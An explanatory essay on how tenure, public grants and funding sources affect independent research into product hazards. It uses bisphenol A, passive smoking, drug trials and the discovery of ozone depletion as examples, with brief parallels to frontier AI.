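# Public research funding and academic tenure as supports for independent hazard science, from ozone and lead to frontier AI

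## What makes a scientist independent of the industry being studied?

Hazard science studies the harms of a product, and it is independent when the product's maker does not control the researchers' pay, funding, access or right to publish. Much of what the public knows about industrial hazards comes from independent research, though companies also test their own products and sometimes find the harm first. In the twentieth century, scientists in universities and government laboratories worked out that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, and that lead from gasoline had spread into air, soil and people's blood. In the United States, most of those scientists relied on some mixture of university salaries and federal money. A few companies make frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and they also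 do a good deal of the research on its dangers. Whether outsiders can do that research depends on their pay, funding, access and right to publish, as it did for the lead and ozone scientists.

Every scientist depends on somebody, so when judging independence it helps to ask what a hazard researcher needs and who can take it away. The main needs are a secure salary, project funding, access to the material or data, and the right to publish whatever the research finds.

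Suppose a toxicologist at a state university suspects that a sealant on school gymnasium floors is harming children's lungs. She wants to measure the vapor in forty gyms and test the breathing of the children who use them. If she is on a one-year appointment and the dean lets it lapse after a call from the manufacturer, the study ends. If her salary is safe but nobody will pay for air samplers and a nurse, she can't do the study. Even with salary and funds, she needs the schools to let her in, and she needs the sealant's recipe or enough of the sealant to analyze. If she got the recipe by signing an agreement that lets the company approve her paper, the company may stop her from publishing what she finds.

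Meeting one of these needs can help meet another. A secure salary gives a scientist time to look for other funds, and those funds can buy a product to test, such as a can of sealant from a hardware store. Products differ most in how outsiders can get access to them. Lead and CFCs were in the air and the sea, where any chemist with good enough instruments could sample them. The strongest AI models run on their makers' computers, and outsiders use them on the makers' terms.

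### What tenure covers

Tenure is the usual way to meet the first need, and it partly meets the fourth. The American version rests on the *1940 Statement of Principles on Academic Freedom and Tenure*, which the American Association of University Professors (AAUP) negotiated with an association of college administrators. Under its terms, a scientist serves a probation of at most seven years and then holds a permanent post, which the university may end only for "adequate cause", retirement for age or a genuine financial crisis. If the facts are in dispute, the accused gets written charges, a hearing, an adviser of their choice and a full stenographic record. Anyone dismissed for an offense short of "moral turpitude" should also get at least a year's salary.

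The same document grants professors and investigators who do not teach "full freedom in research and in the publication of the results", subject to their other duties. It also states that universities should not discipline professors for speaking as citizens. Under a 1964 interpretation, an opinion that a professor voices as a citizen is grounds for dismissal only if it clearly demonstrates unfitness to serve, which a finding that annoys a donor would not do.

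This protection has gaps. Scientists on probation formally have the same freedom, but the university can decline to keep them, with a year's notice, and those are the years in which a young scientist chooses a subject. The Statement does not provide for grants, laboratory space, staff or legal costs. An accused professor may bring a lawyer to the hearing, but nobody else has to pay for one. Tenure also binds only the employer. A manufacturer can still sue, a funding agency can still reject the next proposal, and a tenured professor can still sign a contract that lets a sponsor veto the results.

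The Statement is also not a law. It has force where a university writes it into its contracts, and courts are still working out how much. Tufts University in Massachusetts had copied the key sentences into its tenure policy. Between 2016 and 2019 its medical school, which had been running a $6 million deficit, began to require tenured laboratory scientists to bring in half their salaries from outside, and it tied their laboratory space to their grant income. Eight of them sued. The state's highest court described the consequences in its 2024 opinion, *Henry H. Wortis & others v. Trustees of Tufts College* (FindLaw). Henry Wortis's salary had fallen from $190,176 to $97,047, and his position had been reduced to half time. The salary of Ana Soto, a reproductive toxicologist (someone who studies how chemicals damage reproduction), had fallen from $214,569 to $149,943. The formula depended on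 grant income and not on anyone's findings, but a hazard researcher whose grants dried up for any reason would still lose pay under it.

Tufts's lawyer argued that tenure guarantees lifelong work, but not full-time work or any particular pay, Smith reports in *SJC justices raise concerns about Tufts tenure tinkering*. The court held that "economic security" was a real but ambiguous term of the contract, and sent the question of pay back for more evidence. In April 2026, a state court ordered Tufts to pay nearly $4 million for breaching the professors' tenure contracts, The Tufts Daily reported. The professors had already lost their claim to laboratory space in 2024. The judges concluded that academic freedom protected their choice of research but did not entitle them to a particular laboratory, though Tufts did find space for anyone who was applying for grants. So a tenured salary is enforceable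 to a degree, at least in Massachusetts and under that contract's wording. In 2022, a New York court held that similar wording in New York University's handbook was not binding.

### Hard money and soft money

Soto's pay cut looks less strange given how American medical and public health schools pay their scientists. Hard money is salary that the institution guarantees, and soft money is salary that the scientist has to raise from grants. *Soft money, hard power* describes a school of public health where tenure-track professors got about 20 percent of their salaries from the school, for teaching and committee work, and raised the rest, which is typical of such schools in the United States. Colleagues off the tenure track generally had to raise their entire salaries. One Tufts scientist's original offer letter promised full salary from the school in the first year, 60 percent in the second,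 and no more than half from the third year on.

On top of a project's own costs, a funder pays the scientist's university a percentage for buildings and administration, called indirect costs. The public health school had negotiated a rate of 63 percent, though some of its grants paid only 10 or 15. Tufts expected its scientists to bring in indirect costs at the rate paid by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, or risk losing their laboratories. Under a rule like that, a scientist with plenty of money from a foundation that pays low indirect costs could still lose their laboratory.

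The effect of grant-funded salaries on hazard research is hard to measure, but a scientist who must replace 80 percent of a salary every few years has good reason to choose topics that funders already like and to avoid disputes that would take a year away from writing proposals. *The writing on the wall*, a 2013 opinion article on American biomedical research, blames salaries that depend on grants for discouraging innovation and weakening the ties between scientists and their institutions. It proposes capping the share of salary that anyone can draw from research grants at 90 percent, then lowering the cap in steps to 50 percent over 20 years. The article argues from experience and doesn't test whether scientists on grant-funded salaries avoid awkward subjects, though it is plausible that they do.

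Departments differ widely in how much of a professor's salary they cover. Physics, chemistry and geology departments usually pay their professors for the whole teaching year, so a tenured geochemist can go without a grant for a while and still draw a salary. Toxicologists and epidemiologists, who do much of the work on health hazards, tend to work in the schools that cover the least. Many university scientists have no tenure. "Research track" posts typically carry no long-term security and require the holder to raise part or all of the salary, according to *Obtaining a faculty position in STEM at a research-intensive institution*.

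### Grants, contracts and government jobs

A grant funds a line of inquiry that the scientist proposes, while a contract funds work that the payer specifies. Congress wrote the difference into law in February 1978, and the definitions appear in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Using Procurement Contracts and Grant and Cooperative Agreements* (2021). A federal agency must use a contract when its main purpose is to acquire something for the government's direct benefit or use. It must use a grant when it is supporting a public purpose and does not expect to be substantially involved in the work, or a cooperative agreement if it does expect to be.

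The difference between grants and contracts matters when a study takes an unplanned direction. Scientists on a grant may pursue the new direction with "no expectation of positive or negative results", in the words of NIH's *Questions and Answers Table of Contents*, but those on a contract must deliver what the government ordered. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), a branch of NIH, warns prospective contractors in *Explore the World of Research and Development Contract Solicitations* to expect closer oversight and legally binding deliverables.

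Contract research can still be good research. A contract is a sensible way to buy the same animal test on a long list of chemicals, and NIAID uses contracts for product testing. Sometimes the agency names only a topic and the contractor writes the plan, which comes close to a grant. Some of the most important funding of lead and ozone research came before the legal definitions, so the word "contract" on a federal award from 1960 is weak evidence about who chose the question.

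Before awarding a grant, an agency normally has outside scientists read and score the proposal, a process called peer review. NIAID says it awards grants in order of score. For contracts, the reviewers' scores determine which bids remain under consideration, and the agency then negotiates. Outside scoring makes it harder for one official, or a company with influence over that official, to block a proposal quietly. But if the senior scientists reviewing a proposal to test a product think the product is safe, or consult for its maker, the proposal can score badly without anyone acting in bad faith.

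A scientist with a government job does not have to write grant proposals. A federal laboratory typically pays the whole salary and owns the instruments, and some agencies have legal powers to demand samples or records that no professor has. But one employer then controls all four things the scientist needs. A supervisor can move the scientist to other work, and the agency can delay a manuscript during clearance. A professor with a federal grant depends on separate institutions: the university pays some or all of the salary, the agency pays for the project, and ordinarily neither has to approve the paper.

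The formal recipient of a federal grant is usually the university, so scientists can lose their funding in a dispute between the government and the university that they had no part in. In 2025 the Trump administration froze more than $2.2 billion of Harvard's research funding over allegations of antisemitism, and a federal judge ruled the freeze unconstitutional (*Harvard Research Funding Cuts Are Illegal, Judge Rules*, Harvard Magazine). The judge wrote, in a passage the AAUP quotes, that faculty and graduate students "are at least as connected to the grants" as Harvard is.

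### Public funders, and what they stand to lose

Five federal bodies recur in the American cases. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which lasted from 1946 to 1975, promoted nuclear technology and also funded much basic science at universities. Officers of the Public Health Service, the federal government's old health corps, investigated disease in factories and towns, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) developed within it. The National Science Foundation, which Congress created in 1950, funds basic research, mostly at universities, and has no industry to promote. NASA, the space agency founded in 1958, also pays for measurements of the Earth's atmosphere from aircraft, balloons and satellites. The National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences, a part of NIH that began in the 1960s, studies environmental causes of disease in its own laboratories in North Carolina and gives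 grants to scientists elsewhere.

Public money is the main source of research funding even in fields close to industry. *The enduring pursuit of public science at U.S. land-grant universities* covers professors at the state universities that grew out of agricultural colleges. In both 2005 and 2015, these professors reported that almost 60 percent of their research funding came from federal or state sources and about 16 or 17 percent from private industry and commodity organizations.

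But a public funder can have a stake in the answer. An interested sponsor is any funder, public or private, that stands to lose if the research finds harm, and governments often do. The AEC paid for research on radiation while it promoted the technology that produced it, and this conflict eventually affected some of its own scientists. An army that has spilled a solvent into the groundwater faces a large bill if the solvent turns out to cause cancer. An agriculture department that has recommended a pesticide for ten years risks its reputation if the pesticide proves harmful. A government that is counting on its AI companies for economic growth and military strength would not want to find that their products are dangerous.

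An agency's stake in the findings depends on the question, however, so a poor funder for one subject may be a good one for another. The Atomic Energy Commission had little to lose from evidence that gasoline was harmful. It funded some of the research of Clair Patterson, the geochemist who kept studying lead after he lost the oil companies' support.

### The four needs as a checklist

For any particular scientist, each need comes down to a question about who could take it away.

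| Need | What to ask | What tenure adds |
|---|---|---|
| Secure salary | Who pays it, for how long, and how much of it is hard money? | Protects the post, and protects the pay as far as the contract goes |
| Project money | Who chose the question, and does the payer lose if the answer is harm? | Nothing |
| Access to the material or data | Can the scientist get it without the maker's permission? | Nothing |
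| Right to publish | Does anyone else have to approve the paper? | Protection against the university, but not against a sponsor's contract or a company's lawsuit |

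## Does it matter who pays for hazard research?

In many fields, research that a product's maker pays for favors the product more often than other research does. Nestle (2025), in *Industry-funding analysis of the week*, credits the late Sheldon Krimsky with naming this pattern the funding effect. The effect is a statistical association, so it doesn't by itself show that money changed anyone's findings. In some hazard research, the source of funding predicts a study's conclusion almost perfectly, while in some of the more careful comparisons of drug trials the effect is small and may be zero.

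### Bisphenol A and passive smoking

Bisphenol A (BPA) is used to make polycarbonate plastic and the resin that lines food cans. It leaches into food and can act like the hormone estrogen. In the early 2000s the American Plastics Council, a trade group, paid the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis to review whether low doses affect animals. The Harvard group considered 19 studies and judged the evidence weak. Two biologists, vom Saal and Hughes, then counted 115 published studies of low doses in live animals, 94 of which reported significant effects (*An extensive new literature concerning low-dose effects of bisphenol A*, 2005).

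More than 90 percent of the government-funded studies of low-dose bisphenol A found an effect, and none of the industry-funded studies did. *Large effects from small exposures* (vom Saal and Welshons, 2006) counts 11 industry-funded studies, which leaves 104 funded by government.

| Funder | Reported a low-dose effect | Reported none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical industry | 0 | 11 | 11 |
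| Government | 94 | 10 | 104 |
| All | 94 | 21 | 115 |

All 11 industry studies reported no effect, compared with 10 of the 104 government studies (9.6%). The risk ratio, which is the first share divided by the second, is 10.4, so industry studies were about ten times as likely to report no effect.

An odds ratio compares the odds instead, but the industry's odds are 11 to 0, and calculating them would mean dividing by zero. The usual correction is to add half a study to every cell. The industry's odds then become 11.5/0.5, or 23, and the government's become 10.5/94.5, or 0.111, which gives an odds ratio of 207. The ratio is that large mostly because of the empty cell, so the risk ratio is the better summary.

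Luck is a poor explanation for this pattern, even allowing for some studies being related. If the 21 studies that found no effect had been spread at random among the 115, the chance that they would include all 11 of the industry's studies would be about one in two billion. That figure may understate the chance because it treats every study as independent, when one laboratory may have produced several.

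Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero found a similar split among 106 reviews in *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (1998). Of the 31 reviews whose authors had ties to the tobacco industry, 29 (94 percent) concluded that passive smoking is not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75 (13 percent), a risk ratio of 7. After Barnes and Bero adjusted for each review's quality, topic, year and peer-review status, the odds ratio for an industry tie was still 88, with a 95 percent confidence interval (roughly, the range of values that fit the data) from 16 to 477. The reviewers could all read much the same published studies, so differences in experimental design can't explain much of the gap.

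In a more recent review of nutrition research, University of Queensland researchers examined 500 studies, nearly 80 of which had links to the meat industry. Studies with industry backing were 16 times as likely to draw positive conclusions about meat and health, according to Carile (2026), in *Los estudios vinculados a la industria promueven desproporcionadamente el consumo de carne*.

Ratios like that can depend on very few studies. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship* examined reviews of artificially sweetened drinks and weight. Results were favorable in 3 of the 4 reviews with sweetener-industry funding and 1 of the 23 without industry funding. That gives a risk ratio of 17.25 (3/4 divided by 1/23), with a confidence interval of 2.3 to 127. One more favorable review among the 23 would have halved the ratio.

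### Thousands of drug trials

Drug research offers far larger samples. In Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, Andreas Lundh and colleagues combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, those papers covered more than 8,000 trials. Industry studies were more likely to report that the product worked (risk ratio 1.27, interval 1.17 to 1.37) and to draw a favorable overall conclusion (1.34, interval 1.19 to 1.51). By the first ratio, if 50 of every 100 independent trials reported that a drug worked, about 64 of every 100 industry trials would.

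The best-known evidence on the funding effect is mostly about whether products work. The figure on harms is more relevant to a hazard researcher, but the evidence for it is much weaker. It comes from only four papers, and the risk ratio of 1.37 has a confidence interval of 0.64 to 2.93, which allows for a large effect in either direction. Lundh and colleagues graded this evidence as very low quality.

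Sloppy methods don't seem to be the cause. The industry studies scored about the same as the others on standard checks for bias, and better on blinding (keeping patients or researchers from knowing who got the treatment).

A bigger problem is that companies and public agencies fund different trials. A company may test a promising new drug against a placebo, while an agency compares two old drugs that both work. The company's trial is then more likely to succeed even if everyone involved is scrupulous. To address this, Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues (2023), in *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials*, drew on research that compares similar trials. They combined results from 2,725 trials in 264 meta-analyses, each of which pooled studies of the same question. They calculated a ratio of odds ratios, where a value below 1 means that commercially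 funded trials showed larger benefits. The ratio was 0.95, with an interval of 0.85 to 1.06, which is consistent with no effect.

But the average combined two different results. In research that recorded only whether a company had paid, the ratio was 1.06. In research that assessed the risk that the funder had influenced the trial, it was 0.88 (interval 0.79 to 0.97), an exaggeration of about 12 percent. Nejstgaard and colleagues had planned this split in advance but still wanted the finding confirmed. If it holds up, a sponsor's control matters more than its money, which would be encouraging for research institutes that companies help fund but do not direct.

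A larger project, COMFIT, has assembled 4,936 trials for the same kind of comparison. Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues reported a preliminary ratio of 0.90 (interval 0.84 to 0.96) in *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials*. This ratio came from about a fifth of the data and not from the project's main analysis. The funder was unknown for 35 percent of the trials.

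Results from prominent trials also conflict. *Self-declared stock ownership and association with positive trial outcome* covers trials in general medical journals and adjusts for several kinds of financial tie at once. For-profit funding was not associated with a favorable outcome (odds ratio 1.02), but author stock ownership in the funding company was (odds ratio 3.53).

By contrast, *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reported that 279 of 303 trials funded only by industry favored the sponsor, compared with 85 of 106 where industry shared the cost. The researchers cautioned that this does not necessarily prove bias, according to Scimex's *Industry funding common in recent influential clinical trials*. Successful drugs probably attract more citations than failures, which would raise the share of favorable results in both groups.

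### How a sponsor can tilt the result

A sponsor can get a convenient answer without anyone faking data, most simply by choosing the question. A soda company can pay for excellent research on exercise and never fund a study of sugar, and an AI company that pays outside researchers has the same kind of choice. *The Commercial Determinants of Health and Evidence Synthesis (CODES)*, a 2023 guide for people who review evidence, describes the food, tobacco, gambling and drug industries as steering research toward topics that suit them.

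The BPA dispute shows that even a well-run study can miss an effect if it tests only high doses. In the 1980s, toxicologists had tested no dose below 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day. Even that dose harmed animals, so the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) divided it by 1,000 and treated 50 micrograms as safe. According to vom Saal and Welshons, nobody had tested that figure until vom Saal's group fed pregnant mice 2 or 20 micrograms and reported changes in the reproductive organs of their male offspring.

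The choice of animal can also affect the result. Several often-cited studies that found no low-dose effect of BPA used a strain of rat that, according to vom Saal and Welshons, responds poorly even to potent estrogen drugs. They also objected that many such studies had no positive control, a group of animals given a known estrogen to show that the test can detect one. Without that group, a negative result could mean either that BPA is harmless at that dose or that the rats were insensitive to estrogen. An expert panel of the National Toxicology Program, the federal program that tests chemicals, advised choosing animals based on their responsiveness, "not on convenience and familiarity". Researchers can similarly influence the result of a drug trial through their choice of comparison treatment, because a new painkiller looks better beside a placebo, or too small a dose of a rival, than beside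 the best existing treatment.

A company can also give readers a false picture without altering any results, by running five studies and publishing only the best three. Sponsors can create places to publish as well, such as symposia. *Sponsored symposia on environmental tobacco smoke*, a 1994 article, compares symposium papers with journal articles on secondhand smoke. Of the symposium papers, 46 percent agreed with the tobacco industry's position, compared with 20 percent of the journal articles. Only 22 percent of the symposium papers disclosed their funding, compared with 60 percent of the journal articles.

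Funders can also influence how a study's conclusions are written. Philip Morris commissioned a review of sudden infant death syndrome, and its author at first concluded that secondhand smoke was an independent risk factor. *Changing conclusions on secondhand smoke in a sudden infant death syndrome review* describes how company executives persuaded him to call its role "less well established". By 2004, other medical authors had cited the review at least 19 times. Drug research shows a milder version of the same problem. Lundh and colleagues found that results and conclusions agreed less often in industry-sponsored studies than in others.

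Bias does not always favor the sponsor's product. Krauth, Anglemyer and colleagues, in *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies*, found that only 9 of 19 industry-sponsored animal studies favored the cholesterol drugs, compared with 18 of 28 other studies. Bero, a co-author, suggested in UCSF's *Biases in Animal Studies May Differ From Those In Clinical Trials* (2014) that companies may do best by underestimating a drug's benefits in animals and overestimating them in patients. That is plausible, since human trials are expensive and a company wouldn't want to start one because of inflated animal results. But if a company's interest can explain a result in either direction, the explanation is hard to test.

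### Other reasons for the pattern

Funders can choose investigators who already agree with them. Inside Climate News' *EPA Thought Industry-Funded Scientists Could Support Its Conclusion* looked at papers by two scientists who run a consulting firm, SciPinion. Of the 130 papers that named a funder, 82 percent had corporate sponsors, usually the maker of the substance being studied or its trade group. Consultants like these may be entirely sincere, but the company's money would still affect the literature by determining which sincere people get to do more research.

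The best reply to the BPA tally is that the studies also differ in type. Rochelle Tyl, who directed some of the studies that vom Saal and others criticized, argued in *Basic Exploratory Research versus Guideline-Compliant Studies Used for Hazard Evaluation* (2009) that exploratory research and the studies regulators require have different uses. Regulatory studies follow set guidelines, measure outcomes that other laboratories have validated, and keep records under rules called Good Laboratory Practices. Sponsors typically buy this kind of work by contract. University scientists with grants tend to run smaller experiments on newer outcomes, and these experiments are more likely to find an effect, whether or not it is real.

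Regulators have often sided with the guideline studies. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) set aside seven of eight low-dose studies that *Impact of Bisphenol A and its alternatives on oocyte health* discusses. All eight had reported harm. The FDA's objections included unclear methods, fewer than three doses and fewer than ten replicates. *Why Public Health Agencies Cannot Depend on Good Laboratory Practices*, a 2009 article, makes the opposite complaint, that regulators relied mainly on a few industry-funded studies to declare BPA safe because those studies followed the record-keeping rules. Both complaints can be right, because good records can't correct for the use of insensitive rats or make a small university experiment reliable.

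University scientists also have something to gain from finding harm, because a positive result is usually easier to publish than a negative one and makes a better case for the next grant. Suppose a team measures 20 unrelated outcomes in animals that got a harmless chemical, and calls a result significant if chance would produce it no more than 5 percent of the time. The team has a 64 percent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of at least one false alarm, and if it publishes that alarm, the paper counts as a study that found an effect.

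The list vom Saal and Welshons published includes a rat study of prostate weight at five doses. The differences were significant at the second, fourth and fifth doses but not at the first or third. Hormones can have stronger effects at some low doses than at higher ones, so the effect could have weakened at the third dose, but the inconsistency could also be a sign of noise.

The people who counted the studies were not neutral either. One of them, vom Saal, had produced some of the positive studies in the tally. *Bisphenol A and Risk of Metabolic Disorders* (vom Saal and Myers, 2008) disclosed that he had been an expert witness in a trial about BPA and a consultant for litigation in preparation.

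A large government experiment was meant to help resolve the dispute. Rats got one of five BPA doses, from 2.5 to 25,000 micrograms per kilogram a day, and positive controls got a synthetic estrogen, according to the National Toxicology Program report. In 2018 the government scientists reported no consistent pattern of effects at the lower doses, while several university scientists in the same program reported low-dose effects. Public money had paid for both groups' work, so industry funding alone can't explain the disagreement.

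Adjusting for study quality removes some of these doubts. The passive smoking result held after adjustment, and *Conducting evaluations of evidence that are transparent*, a 2022 review, states that the bias also remains after adjustment in research on drugs, tobacco, food and chemicals. But quality scores are crude, and a checklist may give full marks to a study that addressed the wrong question and used an unsuitable type of rat. Nor can any adjustment show what the same scientists would have found with a different funder.

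### Judging a single study

Suppose, pessimistically, that bias explains the whole gap in the Cochrane review. Bias would then have produced (1.27 − 1)/1.27, or 21 percent, of the favorable industry results. The other 79 percent would have been favorable anyway, and the risk ratio can't be used to tell which are which. The same calculation for BPA attributes about ten of the eleven industry results to bias. But the table would be identical if the industry studies were sound and the harm reported in many of the government-funded ones was only noise. Someone has to examine the experiments to tell which explanation is right.

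Scientists disagree about how regulators should treat a study's funding source. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, recommended in 2014 that the EPA consider funding when it rates a study's risk of bias. *A science-based agenda for health-protective chemical assessments and decisions*, a 2023 consensus statement, proposes a separate rating for funding and authors' financial conflicts, without automatically excluding industry studies. The EPA still wasn't taking funding into account, according to UCSF PRHE (2025), a reproductive health program at the University of California, San Francisco.

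Critics have a fair point that industry-funded studies don't always favor the sponsor's product. In slides from a 2015 EPA meeting, one critic noted that the National Academies had cited statin research as proof of funding bias, although the industry's animal studies had been less favorable to the drugs than studies without industry funding. Automatically discounting industry-funded studies would have adjusted for bias in the wrong direction. Bero herself told the University of Sydney in 2017 that there was "no validated way to detect or evaluate these subtle but systematic biases" in drug studies.

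A funder's name is still a good reason to check who chose the dose and the animals, whether there was a positive control, and whether the sponsor could have stopped publication. It is also a reason to want some studies paid for by other funders, because an outsider may test the dose that the manufacturer left out.

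## How did public money support the discovery and proof of ozone loss?

Government agencies paid for most of the research that showed CFCs were destroying the ozone layer. The first of that money came from the Atomic Energy Commission, which was funding chemistry with radioactive atoms and was not specifically interested in CFCs. After the danger became public in 1974, Congress gave NASA a budget to investigate it. CFC manufacturers also paid for a smaller research program of their own.

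Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule (O₃). Most of it lies in the stratosphere, between about 15 and 50 kilometers up, where it absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise cause more skin cancer and damage crops.

### A new question in an old proposal

F. Sherwood Rowland was a radiochemist, a chemist who works with radioactive atoms. He won a grant at Princeton, his first employer, but the department chairman told him he couldn't hold it alone and should include the chairman, according to *F. Sherwood Rowland* (Finlayson-Pitts, Blake and Ravishankara, 2022). In 1956 he left for the University of Kansas, where funding from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was available when he arrived. Rowland recalls in his Nobel autobiography, also titled *F. Sherwood Rowland*, that this support continued when he moved to the University of California's new Irvine campus in 1964.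 It lasted beyond the AEC's abolition and ended in 1994, under the Department of Energy.

Rowland calls this support a contract, but it worked much like a grant, because each year he proposed what to study. In 1970 he stepped down as department chairman and looked for a new research subject. On a train to Vienna after a conference, he shared a compartment with an AEC official who ran workshops to bring chemists and meteorologists together. The official invited him to Florida, where in January 1972 he heard about measurements by the British scientist James Lovelock, who had found one of the CFCs, CCl₃F, in the air of both hemispheres. The amount roughly equaled all that manufacturers had ever made, which implied that hardly any of it was breaking down.

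Meteorologists liked the gas as a tracer of air movement because it was so inert. Rowland knew that sunlight at high altitude would eventually break it up, and he wondered what would happen then. In early 1973 he included that question in his regular proposal to the AEC, alongside several radiochemistry experiments, and the AEC funded all of it. Mario Molina, who had just finished a doctorate on lasers at Berkeley, joined him that fall in a temporary research post. Rowland offered him a list of projects, and Molina picked the one furthest from what either of them knew.

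They first looked for something in the lower atmosphere that would remove CFCs. Rain washes out gases that dissolve, visible sunlight splits colored ones, and oxidation destroys most compounds that contain carbon-hydrogen bonds. CFCs escape all three. They drift upward for decades until, at 25 or 30 kilometers, they are above most of the ozone and exposed to harsh ultraviolet light, which knocks off a chlorine atom (Cl). Then two reactions follow:

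Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom is unchanged at the end of the cycle and can repeat it. Each cycle turns one ozone molecule and one loose oxygen atom into two molecules of ordinary oxygen. Bonolis writes in *F. Sherwood Rowland* that each chlorine atom destroys about 100,000 ozone molecules. At that rate, a ton of CCl₃F could eventually destroy about 100,000 tons of ozone if each molecule released all three of its chlorine atoms, although sunlight is always making more ozone. Industry was releasing about a million tons of CFCs a year.

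Other chemists had already measured how fast the chlorine reactions run, so Rowland and Molina needed only about three months to see the danger. They sent a short paper to *Nature* in January 1974. It appeared in mid-1974 and, Rowland (1987) recalled, "passed almost unnoticed".

Rowland and Molina wanted to publish their full argument but feared that a journal's referees would take too long to review such a long paper. In July and August they instead wrote a 150-page report and submitted it to the Atomic Energy Commission, which required only a year-end summary. They took five copies to the American Chemical Society's September meeting, where a press conference brought national coverage, and sent out about 250 more in the following weeks. In October the National Academy of Sciences hurriedly convened a panel that included Rowland. The panel's chairman arranged for a review journal to publish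 the report, treating it as already refereed.

Rowland does not mention the AEC asking to approve any of this. The agency treated some of its own radiation researchers very differently, but it had little at stake in CFCs.

### Chlorine from the space shuttle

Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone, both at the University of Michigan, worked out the chain reaction by which chlorine destroys ozone before Rowland and Molina did. They found it earlier in 1973 and presented it in Kyoto that September, according to All Our Yesterdays' *September 10, 1973- Ozone concerns on display in Kyoto* (2023). They were studying chlorine from volcanoes and from the solid-fuel rockets that NASA planned for the space shuttle, but neither source seemed large enough to matter much. When they heard about CFCs, they added a note to the proofs of their paper.

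NASA probably paid for the Michigan pair's work. Lambright (2005), in *NASA and the Environment*, an official history, describes a report NASA commissioned in 1973, which found that the shuttle would release chlorine into the stratosphere. The pair probably contributed to that report, but this is inferred from the matching subject and date, not from a documented grant.

NASA had a stake in the results of the work it sponsored. President Nixon had approved the shuttle in 1972, a year after Congress killed a supersonic airliner that environmentalists had attacked partly as a threat to ozone. NASA's Johnson Space Center first tried to suppress the 1973 report, but headquarters overruled it, published the report and set up an office to study the shuttle's environmental effects. Outside scientists might have waited much longer for the report if senior officials had not chosen to release it.

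### Congress gives NASA the job

By late 1974 several agencies wanted to lead a national ozone program. The main contenders were NASA and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), but the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was eager too. In an internal memo, NASA treated its own stake in the answer as a reason it should lead, citing its "considerable interest and motivation because of the Shuttle chlorine problem".

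Senator Moss of Utah, whose committee oversaw NASA, concluded from that December's hearings that perhaps no more than a hundred people worldwide studied the chemistry of the upper atmosphere. In June 1975 Congress directed NASA to run "a comprehensive program of research, technology and monitoring" of the upper atmosphere. The program got $7.5 million in its first year and $11.6 million in fiscal 1977. Congress appropriated a further $115.5 million for satellite development.

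Support for the research came easily, partly because it let politicians put off regulation. The Ford administration and the $8 billion CFC industry both wanted research before regulation. Meanwhile, evidence for Rowland and Molina's theory accumulated. In 1975 two groups sent up balloons carrying empty containers that opened in the stratosphere to collect air. The amounts of CCl₃F in the samples closely matched the theory's predictions for each height. In 1978 the United States banned CFCs in most spray cans, but refrigerators and air conditioners kept using them.

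The Reagan administration opposed further regulation but approved of basic research, and the NASA program received between $20 million and $30 million a year, not counting satellites. But the funding did not guarantee that unwelcome findings would be taken seriously. In 1981 Donald Heath, a NASA satellite researcher, told the EPA that the world had lost 1 percent of its ozone. The EPA called his views "mildly suggestive." Heath later said, "There was so much opposition to it; I sort of let it die."

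Problems with Heath's data complicate the account of him as a scientist silenced for being right. He went on to report a 4 percent global ozone loss over seven years, but an international panel later found that his satellite instruments had degraded. Ground measurements still showed a loss, though a smaller one, of 1.7 to 3 percent in parts of the Northern Hemisphere.

Robert Watson, a British-born chemist whose doctorate was on chlorine, ran the NASA program from 1980. He took the danger seriously, but in 1984 he sided with industry in asking for more data before further bans. NASA controlled about 70 percent of federal spending on ozone research, which let Watson organize big joint projects but left scientists NASA turned down with few other federal agencies to try.

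NASA had reasons to find harm as well as to deny it. Its managers hoped ozone research would lead to a much larger Earth observation program, and the agency badly needed a success after the *Challenger* disaster of 1986. A skeptic about CFCs could fairly cite these motives as a reason not to rely on NASA alone.

### Readings from Halley Bay

The evidence that changed the politics came from a much smaller operation run by the British Antarctic Survey, a government institute. The Survey had measured ozone regularly at two Antarctic stations, Halley Bay and the Argentine Islands, since 1957. Observers used a Dobson spectrophotometer, which compares the brightness of sunlight at different ultraviolet wavelengths. The more ozone overhead, the dimmer the wavelengths it absorbs.

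Scientists started the record for the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, long before anyone worried about CFCs. The Natural Environment Research Council (NERC), the British public body that funds the survey, reports spending £14.1 million on this monitoring between 1957 and 2015 (NERC's *Ozone hole* (2023)). That averages about £240,000 a year, but the total includes an unspecified amount spent after the discovery.

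A long record is useful only if someone keeps it consistent. Farman (1977), in *Ozone measurements at British Antarctic Survey stations*, found that the instruments had been using inconsistent constants, and recalculated the data. The survey hired Jonathan Shanklin that year. In *Jon Shanklin*, an interview with Norton (1999), he described a backlog of ozone readings that the survey didn't have the staff to process. Typists keyed in about ten years of figures, and Shanklin checked them for mistakes, such as 1s that looked like 7s and times that observers had taken from the station's local clock.

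In the 1981–82 season, a new instrument was run beside the old one at Halley Bay for two weeks. Their readings agreed, so a change of instrument could not explain the fall in ozone. Joseph Farman led the work. After his death, the American Meteorological Society recounted that his superiors had doubted the point of continuing because NASA satellites were already monitoring ozone over Antarctica.

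In May 1985, Farman, Shanklin and Brian Gardiner reported in *Nature* that spring ozone above Halley Bay in Antarctica had fallen by roughly half over about a decade. Computer models had predicted a loss of a few percent over many decades. The three scientists suggested that CFCs were responsible, but they had a correlation and no measurements of the chemistry.

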